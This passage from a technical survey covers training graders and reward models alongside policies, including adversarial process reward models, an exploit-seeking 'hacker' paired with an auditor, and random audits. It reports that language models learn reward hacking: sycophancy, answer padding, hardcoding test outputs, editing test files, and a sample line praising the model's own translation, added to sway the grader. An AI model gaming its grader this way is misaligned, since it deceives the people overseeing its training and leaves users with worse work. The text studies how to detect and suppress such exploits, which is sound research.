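At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. After 100 steps the players are at about 61% of their starting distance, whereas without the pull they would be 64% farther away than they started. Larger steps need a stronger pull. At η = 0.2 with the same pull, the factor is 1.0004 and the players slowly drift outward.

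The pull in this example is toward the true equilibrium, which a developer wouldn't normally know. A KL penalty instead pulls a policy toward its reference model. If the players start at x = 1, y = 1 and a penalty of strength 0.1 pulls them back toward that point, they settle near x = −0.09, y = 0.11, close to the equilibrium. With strength 1 they settle much sooner, but at x = 0, y = 1. A stronger penalty makes training more stable, but the players settle farther from the original game's equilibrium.

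Regularizing only the grader can be enough to make training converge. Fiez and Ratliff prove that if a GAN's generator can match the real data, a gradient penalty on the discriminator makes training converge at any ratio of learning rates when it starts near the equilibrium. When they trained GANs on photographs, they found a trade-off between this ratio and the strength of the penalty, so a developer has to tune the two together.

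### Updates that look ahead

Extragradient and optimistic updates stabilize the players without a reference point. An extragradient update first takes a trial step for both players, measures the gradients where that step lands, then goes back and applies those gradients from the original position. In the xy game this works out to

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) and y′ = y + η(x − ηy)

which is exactly a pull toward zero of strength η. With steps of 0.1, the squared distance again shrinks by a factor of 0.9901 per step. The pull now comes from the game itself and points at the game's own equilibrium, so it doesn't shift the resting point. The cost is that every update needs two gradient computations.

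Optimistic updates avoid most of that cost by reusing the previous gradient:

z_(t+1) = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_(t−1)))

Here z_t contains both players' parameters at step t, and F(z_t) contains the gradients that each player would descend. If the gradient has been turning, the update corrects in advance for further turning. In the xy game with steps of 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium is eventually multiplied by about 0.990 at each step, nearly the same as with extragradient.

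### A process reward model trained against a generator of errors

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) combined regularization of both the reward model and its adversary with optimistic updates. A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than the solution as a whole. Human labels for single steps are expensive, so the researchers trained the adversary, called the generator, to produce mistakes by rewriting correct steps from worked mathematics solutions. The generator earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns +1 for each right judgment and −1 for each wrong one.

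The anchor is a program that compares the rewritten step with the original. It requires the two to be similar in wording and length, then tests whether the algebra and the numbers still agree. This gives exact labels for many errors, but only for small edits to an existing solution.

The generator's errors grew subtler during training. In one problem, a player rolls a die whose faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd or even. At step 500, the generator miscounted the odd faces. By step 3,000, it calculated the probability correctly for each case but gave them equal weight when averaging, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

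Each player's objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from its starting model and an entropy bonus for keeping its choices varied. Juneja and colleagues argue that these terms make each objective strongly concave in the player's own policy, with a single peak. They conclude that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that optimistic or extragradient updates approach it at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

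The argument has a gap because the two rewards don't sum to a constant. In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, strong concavity on both sides is enough for the conclusion, since the players' effects on each other cancel. Suppose instead that two players choose x and y between −1 and 1, one maximizing 2xy − x²/2 and the other 2xy − y²/2. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own variable, yet (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are all Nash equilibria, and gradient steps move away from (0, 0). The conclusion also requires the regularization to outweigh the players' effects on each other. The experiments gave the KL and entropy terms a weight of only 0.01, while rewards ranged from −1 to 1.

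The theorem also concerns probability distributions over answers, whereas training adjusts the weights of a neural network. Juneja and colleagues point out this difference themselves and say they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

Their appendix gives a formula for a player's best response under a KL penalty. If V(a) is the payoff of option a, π₀(a) is its probability under the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty, the player chooses a with probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(V(a)/β). Every option that the reference model sometimes chooses keeps some probability, so the generator can't collapse onto a single kind of error. A policy's exploits persist for the same reason. In the inspection game with β = 0.1 and a reference model that exploits 1% of the time, exploits earn 0.4 more than honest work if the grader accepts everything. The policy then exploits about 36% of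 the time, whereas it would always exploit without the penalty. If exploits earn 0.2 less than honest work, the policy still exploits about 0.14% of the time.

In the experiments, the generator and the reward model were both copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Training alternated between them, with one frozen while the other received five updates. Half of the reward model's data was correct steps, and half came from current and past versions of the generator. After training, the reward model guided larger models through test problems by judging each step, with up to five attempts per step.

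Juneja and colleagues report an average accuracy 3.4 points above that of ReST-MCTS, the strongest reward model they compared it with, which learns from searches over possible solutions. However, the plain average of their individual scores across four solver models and five benchmarks gives an advantage of 2.3 points. For one solver, Gemma-3-27B, the reported averages differ by 12.6 points, but the gap is at most 6.4 points on any single benchmark, so at least one of those averages must be wrong. The adversarially trained model still scored higher on most benchmarks, with its largest gains on olympiad problems.

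The ablation gives more evidence about stability. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, accuracy over three benchmarks was 85.2% for the full method, 80.9% without the entropy bonus, 79.2% without optimistic updates and 78.4% without either. Without optimistic updates, the method did worse than ReST-MCTS on all three benchmarks, so adversarial training helped only when the optimizer took the game into account.

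The researchers also used the finished reward model to train a new policy, Gemma-3-12B, with GRPO. It solved 86.8% of problems on a standard mathematics benchmark, compared with 80.0% after training on final answers alone and 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS reward model. This is some evidence that the reward model is robust, since the policy's true accuracy rose while it trained against a frozen grader. But the reward also included a check of the final answer, which limited how much reward the policy could get from an exploit.

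The reward model still accepted some bad steps. In one, the solver applied a convergence test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate term by term. In another, it used an inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to produce such errors, which would make this a Search failure.

### More modest guarantees

Two papers from 2026 regularize similar games but prove less about them. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to fill in tax forms and a verifier to challenge its entries, with a KL penalty on both models. They show that training follows a smooth path and that both models' gradients are zero at its stable endpoints. Such an endpoint is a Nash equilibrium only if each model is also at a local optimum, which the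 theorem doesn't establish. The gains were small. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 57%, compared with 55% for the best method that trained only the generator.

Dann and colleagues put the KL penalty on the attacker, which keeps the attacker from concentrating entirely on the simulator's worst cases. If both sides learn well by the hindsight measure, the average of their strategies over time approaches an equilibrium. They say this rules out cycling, but the average can converge while the players keep cycling, as in the xy game with alternating steps.

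Their experiment on a simulated hopping robot shows the benefit of restraining the attacker. One version capped the weight of the attacker's cases in the simulator's training at three times normal, and another capped it at ten times. Where the robot's motion is hardest to predict, the simulator's error was 0.077 with the lower cap, 0.119 with the higher cap and 0.140 with ordinary training. The results also varied much less between runs with the lower cap.

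### Why old exploits belong in the training data

None of these methods stops a grader from forgetting exploits that the policy has abandoned. A replay buffer counters this by mixing stored outputs into each batch.

In the inspection game, adding a small share of old exploits to the grader's training data can cut the equilibrium exploit rate by almost half. The grader raises its checking rate when more than 10% of the answers in its data are exploits, and lowers it otherwise. If 5% of the data comes from a store of old exploits, the total reaches 10% when the current policy exploits only about 5.3% of the time, because 0.95 × 5.3% + 5% is about 10%. The equilibrium exploit rate therefore falls from 10% to about 5.3%. If the stored share is above 10%, the grader keeps raising its checking rate until it checks every answer. It then loses 0.1 in payoff for each check, and the policy has no reason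 to exploit. Replay can thus supply some of the commitment that a learning grader lacks, provided that the old exploits are still worth catching.

### The hacker and the auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing, or ARA, combines most of these devices. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, start from an ordinary reward model and freeze it. They then train two models around it. The hacker is an exploit-seeker, a language model that looks for answers the reward model overrates. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The hacker maximizes

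E[R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)] − β · KL(hacker ‖ starting model)

where R is the frozen reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimate, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. An answer that the auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine loses about 0.05, and one that it rates at 10% loses about 1.15. The hacker therefore has to find answers that score highly and also look genuine.

The auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and exploits. The genuine ones are the answers people preferred in the original comparison data, checked against a measure of correctness for each task. The exploits come from the hacker, but a high-scoring hacker answer might simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues give each one a suspicion score, (1 − C) · G. G is how far the answer's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the answer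 differs from the rejected one in the same direction, inside the reward model, as the preferred answer does. For example, if the rejected answer scores 0.2, the preferred one 0.6 and the hacker's 0.8, G is 0.5. The suspicion score is then 0.45 if C is 0.1, but only 0.05 if C is 0.9, in which case the auditor probably shouldn't treat the answer as an exploit.

Four devices keep the two sides in balance. During a warm-up of 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates. After that, to let the hacker catch up, the auditor updates only when its average estimate for recent hacker answers is above 0.5, which means that the hacker is fooling it. A replay buffer holds 1,000 past answers that looked suspicious but got past the auditor. The hacker also trains against a slow-moving average of the auditor, which keeps 99.5% of its old value at each update and takes about 138 updates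 to move halfway to a new one.

The averaging is meant to prevent oscillation, but a lag alone doesn't do that. In the xy game, a player that responds to a slow average of its opponent spirals outward even with tiny steps, because it keeps reacting to the opponent's past positions. ARA's hacker also has a KL penalty, which can damp the oscillation.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a fresh policy on the reward R · A^γ, where A is the auditor's rating and γ is 2, or 3 for code. When γ is 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. This suppresses exploits only if R is positive, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero raises it.

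### What ARA achieved

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit: agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming visible code tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. They compared ARA with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with methods that repair the reward model. One of these, Adv-RM, retrains the reward model on adversarial examples. Another retrains it once on the answers that ARA's hacker found. The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow.

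| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

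ARA removed most of the sycophancy and padding that PPO had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Code gaming fell by two thirds from PPO's level but remained nearly five times as common as in the starting model. The reward model retrained on the same hacker's answers did worse than ARA, so the auditor contributed something beyond extra data. That comparison used only one round of retraining, and more rounds might have closed some of the gap.

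The ablations varied one setting at a time. The default values are in bold.

| Setting | Values tried | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker updates per auditor update | 3, **5**, 7, 10 | 24.1%, **18.4%**, 19.2%, 22.2% |
| Replay buffer size | 250, 500, **1,000**, 2,000 | 25.0%, 21.5%, **18.4%**, 18.1% |
| Warm-up steps | 0, 100, **200**, 400 | 25.5%, 21.2%, **18.4%**, 19.0% |
| Estimate above which the auditor updates | 0.4, **0.5**, 0.6, 0.7 | 22.8%, **18.4%**, 19.6%, 21.0% |
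| Share of old auditor kept in the average | 0.990, **0.995**, 0.999 | 21.5%, **18.4%**, 18.9% |
| Weight on evading the auditor | 0.1, 0.3, **0.5**, 0.7, 1.0 | 29.6%, 21.7%, **18.4%**, 17.9%, 17.5% |

The update ratio shows both sides of the dilemma, since an auditor that learns too fast or too slowly lets through more gaming. In Pásztor and colleagues' two-policy game, a moderate ratio of step sizes also beat a high one for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The differences in ARA are modest, though. Even the worst setting in the table halved PPO's rate of gaming, and gaps as small as 18.4% against 19.2% may be noise, since the table gives no spread between runs. Beigi and colleagues describe the fixed ratio as applying only to the warm-up, so much of its effect must come from how the first 200 steps shape the rest of training.

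A larger buffer helped up to the default size, which supports the case for keeping old exploits in memory. But a full buffer discards the examples that the auditor now catches easily, so an exploit that the hacker has given up can disappear from the data. The auditor may then forget it, and no example would be left in the buffer to show this.

Training the hacker with more weight on evading the auditor produced an auditor that allowed less gaming. At the highest weight, however, the policy's code passed held-out tests only 35.8% of the time, less often than with ordinary PPO.

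### How exploits and detection transfer

Exploits spread from one kind of task to another. Training a model only to game code also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model only on sycophancy raised the rate at which it gamed code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection transferred less evenly between domains. Beigi and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that the auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor trained on sycophancy or padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test task was code gaming. Defence followed the same pattern. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178 but lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that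 an auditor will work in a domain it wasn't trained on, even though a policy may carry the habit of exploiting into that domain.

The auditor may also be partly learning who wrote an answer, as a GAN's discriminator does, because its genuine examples come from a dataset and its exploits from the hacker. When Beigi and colleagues labelled every hacker answer an exploit, without using the suspicion score, the auditor still cut code gaming to 27.9%. Filtering by suspicion score cut it further, to 18.4%, slightly better than the 19.8% they got by labelling exploits with the task's own measure of correctness. This suggests that the suspicion score picks out real exploits fairly well, but it doesn't rule out that the auditor is partly learning who wrote an answer.

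### Whether the audited reward is robust

ARA trains its last policy with a fixed reward model, a fixed auditor and a fixed rule for combining them, and any of the three could be wrong. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor can stay frozen because a hacker trained to evade it has already tested it, and ordinary training puts it under less pressure. It isn't clear that the pressure is lower, because the policy had half the hacker's learning rate but also a KL penalty half as strong, which left it freer to move away from the starting model.

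That second stage partly tests the reward's robustness, since it trains a fresh policy against a frozen grader. By that test, the reward for code was not robust. Training against the audited reward still raised the policy's rate of gaming from 3.8% to 18.4%.

The frozen reward model limits how much an auditor can do about this. Among the highest-scoring code answers that Beigi and colleagues examined, 303 were exploits and only 2 were genuine. The auditor can lower the scores of exploits, but it can't raise the scores of honest solutions that the reward model has underrated. The researchers also acknowledge that their method may miss faults in the preference data and exploits that resemble the answers people preferred. A better-balanced contest between hacker and auditor can't repair these failures of Truth.

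Beigi and colleagues' hacker always faced an auditor that could respond, and they did not train a new hacker against the finished combination of reward model and auditor. The policy that faced the frozen auditor was not rewarded specifically for finding exploits. An attacker with a larger model, a longer training run or a weaker KL penalty might raise the gaming rate well above 18.4%.

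## Where the grader's corrections come from

Beigi and colleagues' auditor could learn to recognise exploits because people had already compared the answers in its dataset. Without those comparisons, it could have learned only from the frozen reward model's scores, including the wrong ones. Every co-training scheme needs an anchor like these comparisons. The premise of Truth holds only if the anchor's labels are right and cover the answers the policy actually gives.

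A grader can't correct a mistake by training on its own verdict. Suppose it gives an exploit a 90% probability of being a good answer. Under the usual training loss, each update moves the score behind that probability in proportion to the label minus the probability. If the label is the grader's own 0.9, the difference is zero and nothing changes. If the developer rounds the verdict to "good", the label is 1, and the update raises the probability further. The correct label, 0, has to come from a source other than the grader.

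### Exact checks that cover only some answers

A verifier that compares final answers with reference answers is rarely wrong when it accepts an answer, but it rejects many correct answers in formats it can't parse. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the checker Math-Verify. Of the 360 answers it accepted on a labelled test set, 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. The set contained 549 correct answers, so Math-Verify's recall was only 63%. A language-model judge, Qwen3-4B, had 90% precision and 99% recall on the same set.

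Cooper is a co-training method that uses a learned reward model to score every answer and the checker to correct the reward model. For each question, a training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 answers. The reward model scores each one after reading the question and the reference answer, and GRPO updates the policy on these scores.
2. The program picks at random one answer that Math-Verify accepts.
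3. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that its reasoning ends in a wrong result. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
4. The reward model's update lowers the loss −log σ(R(correct) − R(corrupted)), where R is its raw score and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with training on Math-Verify alone and with training on the same reward model kept frozen. The table below gives the accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in percent, and its last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

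| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.1 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 20.2 | 39.3 | 54.6 |
| Math-Verify alone | 76.4 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 30.8 | 72.0 | 29.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| Cooper | 77.0 | 87.7 | 58.1 | 23.2 | 44.2 | 58.0 |

When the reward model was frozen, its scores jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while the policy's accuracy collapsed. The paper gives an average of 38.91 for this run, which doesn't match the five scores it reports for the run, so the collapse was worse than the average suggests. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

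Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point, both here and with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. The experiments show that an exact check can stop a reward model from collapsing, but not that the reward model adds much when the check can itself serve as the reward. The reward model might add more on tasks where the check covers fewer answers.

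The reward model's corrections also never included the exploit that ruined the frozen run. Its negative examples were correct answers with corrupted endings, and the procedure never labels the policy's own high-scoring wrong answers. The corrupted examples probably taught the reward model to compare the final result with the reference more carefully, which would block many exploits at once, but an exploit that works in some other way could survive. If an exploit takes over all 16 answers to a question, Math-Verify accepts none of them and the reward model skips that question, so it gets no corrections from the questions where the exploit is most widespread.

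The negative labels are less certain than the positive ones. Only 72% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected on the test set were wrong. If the assistant tries to spoil a correct answer but only changes its format, the reward model learns to score a correct answer lower.

Hong and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy on the test set stayed near 89.7% throughout co-training, which they take as a sign of stability. But the frozen reward model had scored 89.4% on the same test set, and the policy still learned to exploit that model. So accuracy on this test set couldn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the grader.

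### Demonstrations

No program can check the quality of poems, essays and much other work, but people have produced many good examples. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method that uses such examples as its only supervision. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic sees that answer beside an expert's, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

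In the mathematics experiments, the critic earned 1 for correctly naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake. It therefore does best to name an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. The policy earned 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 when the critic declared a tie.

The pairs and ties solve a problem that Cai and colleagues had with a critic that judged one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert's level, that critic had little basis for telling their answers apart, and its guesses made the policy's reward very noisy. With pairs, the critic can compare the policy's answer with the expert's, and a tie gives an equally good policy a steady reward. After about 150 steps, the critic called a tie around 70% of the time. Too many ties are a problem, because a policy that earns 0.6 for every answer learns nothing. When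 Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, the critic called every pair a tie.

RARO also draws half of its critic's training pairs from a replay buffer of all the policy's past answers, and the other half from its current ones. Without the buffer, the critic kept losing its ability to detect earlier tricks, and the policy cycled through them. The critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps, and eventually it scored every comparison as a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 29.6% accuracy on DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, reached 35.4% without the buffer and 41.3% with it.

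Demonstrations were a good source of corrections, but an exact check worked better. On DeepMath, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO, 49.3% with the best other method that used no verifier, and 66.2% with a verifier. On poetry, GPT-5 preferred the RARO model's poem to the published original 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained only to imitate the poems.

The critic had also learned something about the quality of answers, not just who wrote them. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each problem, then used the critic to pick one by knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, and the critic couldn't have chosen by authorship because the policy wrote every answer. But choosing among 16 answers is a much weaker search than training a new policy.

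According to the appendix, training on poetry was unstable. The rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated, as did the score on held-out prompts, though that score trended upward. The reported results come from the checkpoint with the best validation score, and computing that score required the exact verifier for mathematics and GPT-5 for poetry. A developer with only demonstrations couldn't tell which checkpoint to keep.

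Demonstrations can correct any exploit that makes the policy's work look unlike an expert's, but they can't train a critic to prefer an answer that is better than the expert's. RARO is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal. Its critic learns to distinguish the expert's answers from the policy's, like a GAN's discriminator. The option to call a tie weakens the critic's incentive to do this, but it can still get more reward by recognising the expert's style than by calling two good answers equal.

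### Combining demonstrations with a check

Damani and colleagues combined a verifier with a discriminator in a number-puzzle experiment where 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating by editing the test file. The policy's cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator recognised it as typical of the policy. Policies trained on the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time, whether they had no KL penalty or one at either of two strengths.

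This result is better than the theory predicts. An ideal discriminator gives an answer the score ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is how common that answer is among the demonstrations and π is how common it is among the policy's passing answers. Suppose cheating makes up 10% of the demonstrations and 2% of the policy's passing answers, and the two kinds of cheating look alike. A cheating answer then scores about 0.83 and an honest one about 0.48, so the policy should cheat more. The policy didn't, which suggests that its cheating looked different from the demonstrated kind, or that the discriminator was far from ideal. Demonstrations that contain exploits may therefore be more dangerous than this experiment indicates.

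Damani and colleagues used several techniques to keep training stable. The discriminator trained alone for 20 steps before the policy started, and it later updated only when its accuracy on the newest answers fell below 80%. Half of its examples of the policy's answers were recent, and the other half were sampled roughly uniformly from all the policy's passing answers so far. In story writing, a discriminator given full stories judged them largely by length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given summaries of plot, style and tone instead. The paper lists instability as a limitation that engineering had reduced but not removed.

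### Audits

An audit finds the true label of one answer that the grader accepted. It can catch an exploit that resembles expert work and passes every check, but a careful audit is expensive, so developers need to know how few audits are enough. Moya and colleagues answer this question for a policy that trains against a fixed, imperfect verifier.

They assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The probability of acceptance, p, is then the probability of a correct answer, p_G, plus that of an exploit, p_H. Ordinary training follows the gradient of p, which rewards both equally. The simplest correction also pushes down the probability of the exploits that audits have found, p_A. Because all answers depend on the same parameters, this can suppress correct answers as well. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change p:

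u = −λ P⊥ ∇p_A

Here λ is the strength of the correction, and P⊥ removes the component along the gradient of p. Since the correction leaves the growth of p unchanged, any probability it takes from exploits goes to correct answers.

If audits cover every exploit that the policy produces, exploits become rarer and correct answers more common whenever

λ‖P⊥ ∇p_H‖² > ∇p_H · ∇p

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases exploits. If the correction stays effective throughout training, the exploits' share q of accepted answers obeys

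q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where κ measures how well the correction works and D is the largest pressure toward exploits. The initial share fades away, and a remainder persists that shrinks as the correction gets stronger.

Fewer audits are enough if the updates that suppress audited exploits also suppress the others. Formally, P⊥∇p_A and P⊥∇p_H must point in broadly the same direction. This is plausible when all the exploits are variations on one trick, but an unrelated trick that no audit has found could keep spreading. Auditing at random helps because any accepted answer could then be audited. If the program audits a quarter of accepted answers and gives each exploit it finds four times the weight, the estimated correction is right on average. Very low audit rates make the estimate noisy, so individual updates may go in the wrong direction.

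Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task in which the verifier checks only the last two digits. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on 320 answers in each run. The results on test prompts are averages over five runs, except those for the starting model.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
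| Verifier only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took 72 labels per run on average and kept most of the benefit. The projection, the main theoretical idea, sped up learning but made no difference to the final result. With full auditing, the projected version was 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simple version.

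The task was favourable to audits. The prompts offered only one exploit, copying a hint, so suppressing one instance suppressed the rest. The starting model already solved 30.5% of problems, which gave training many honest solutions to reinforce. The audit labels were exact, and each correction was at least as large as the ordinary update it opposed. The 72 labels amounted to more than a fifth of all the answers in the run, and labelling at that rate would be very expensive in a run with millions of answers.

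The audits corrected the policy's updates but did not change the verifier, so a new policy trained on that verifier alone would presumably learn to copy the hint again. The verifier and the audits together might be robust. With a constant λ, the simple correction is equivalent to subtracting λ divided by the audit rate from the policy's reward for each exploit caught. If λ is 2 and the audit rate is a quarter, the penalty is 8, and an exploit's average reward is 1 − 8/4 = −1. This reward discourages exploits as long as random audits continue and the auditor can recognise them.

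### Fresh human labels

People can judge answers that no program can check, and they can recognise an exploit that nobody had foreseen. But their labels go out of date as the policy's answers change. The usual remedy is repeated rounds of labelling and retraining, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls effective but expensive and time-consuming. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, names the cost of collecting preferences and the need to collect them on the current model's answers as the two main challenges. The need for fresh labels adds to the cost, since a developer has to keep paying for them.

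*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports how much human feedback it took to train agents on one narrow task, building a tower in a simulated world by following people's instructions. People first interacted for 55,000 episodes with an agent trained by imitation. The researchers annotated these episodes with human feedback and used them to train a reward model and a new agent. People then generated another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, and the researchers annotated these and repeated the training on the combined data. Each round produced a better agent, and the two rounds together took 121,000 annotated episodes. The second reward model had both more data and fresher data, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

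*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares two policies trained against reward models that were each built on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model used only original comparisons. For the second, about a third of the comparisons came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning, and another third came from answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so for a fixed number of labels it matters which answers people judge.

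The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of the helpful-and-harmless assistant and of Llama 2 typically ran the cycle weekly. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to exploit the frozen reward model in about 120 steps. Cai and colleagues measured 250 to 270 seconds per step for ordinary reinforcement learning on models of about that size, so 120 steps would take eight or nine hours. With weekly labels, an exploit could dominate training for days before anyone corrected the grader. Developers can limit the damage by training in rounds, as the helpful-and-harmless assistant's developers did, training new reward models and policies each time. Wolf and colleagues' experiments on this kind of retraining don't account for the cost or the delay, because a reward model supplied their labels.

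### Training without an anchor

Moya and colleagues also prove that when the verifier is the only source of labels, a monitor that reads only the training records can't tell whether the verifier is accepting exploits. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every answer it accepts is correct, and in the other, some are exploits. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same answers, updates and records. The monitor therefore behaves identically in both, and its chance of detecting exploits in the second world equals its chance of a false alarm in the first. Longer training and more complete records don't help.

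Knowing that exploits exist isn't enough either. For any monitor and any accepted answer, some assignment of correctness fits the records and makes the monitor wrong about that answer at least half the time. No adjustment based on the records can guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers. If swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" leaves the records unchanged, an adjustment that removes exploits under one labelling removes correct answers under the other. This also applies to regularization. When Moya and colleagues penalised the size of the reward gradient in simulations, the same run suppressed either exploits or correct answers, depending on which labelling they assumed.

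These results rule out a method that is guaranteed to work whichever answers are correct. A method may still work on a particular task if information from outside the training records narrows down which answers could be correct. Some schemes get that information from another model, such as a validator that rules on a critic's objections, a judge in a debate, or a generator that writes its own problems and answer keys. The grader can then learn only what that model gets right. Knowledge of the task or the verifier can also help. In the digit-replacement task, a developer can read the verifier's code, see that it compares only the last two digits, and so find the flaw without labelling any answers.

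## Training a separate exploit-seeker

An anchor can correct a grader only on answers that some model has written, so a developer has to decide which model will look for exploits. In most of the methods described so far, the policy meant for deployment finds them during training. The developer can instead train a separate exploit-seeker, use the exploits it finds to improve the grader, and then discard the exploit-seeker.

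An exploit-seeker can produce harder examples because it is rewarded for finding them. Suppose the translation policy already gets nearly full marks for honest translations. It gains almost nothing by ending a letter with "This translation deserves full marks", so training may never lead it to do that. A model rewarded only for bad translations that score highly has a strong incentive to find that sentence. A later policy would have the same incentive whenever it got a letter it couldn't translate.

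Separate training also keeps exploits out of the deployed policy. When the deployed policy itself searches for exploits, it earns reward for each one until the grader is trained to catch it, and the habit can spread to other tasks, as it did from code to sycophancy in Beigi and colleagues' experiments.

A separate exploit-seeker optimizes a different reward from the policy, so it may learn to produce gibberish that the policy would never write and miss a shortcut that the policy would find within hours. Its training also needs some way to tell exploits from good answers, since a model rewarded only for high scores might learn to write good answers instead. Juneja and colleagues could check their generator's errors with a program, but no such program exists for most open-ended answers.

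### Disagreement as the sign of an exploit

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model to identify exploits of the first. Their method, Adv-RM, assumes that reward models give unreliable scores to answers unlike their training data, and that two reward models will tend to make different mistakes on such answers. If the first model scores such an answer very high and the second very low, the answer is probably an exploit of the first.

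The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward for answer y to prompt x is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second reward model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 2 on R₁ and −1 on R₂ earns 12, while one that scores 2 on both earns −18. The heavy weight on R₂ matters because the models could also disagree about a good answer that both score highly, but to different degrees. In a simulated test, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with unequal weights and 16% of the time with equal ones.

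Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the answers that beat T(x) and whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above normal for the starting policy. They pair each one with an above-average answer from the starting policy and label the attacker's answer as the worse of the two, which requires no new human labels. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons. Next, they train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data and attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

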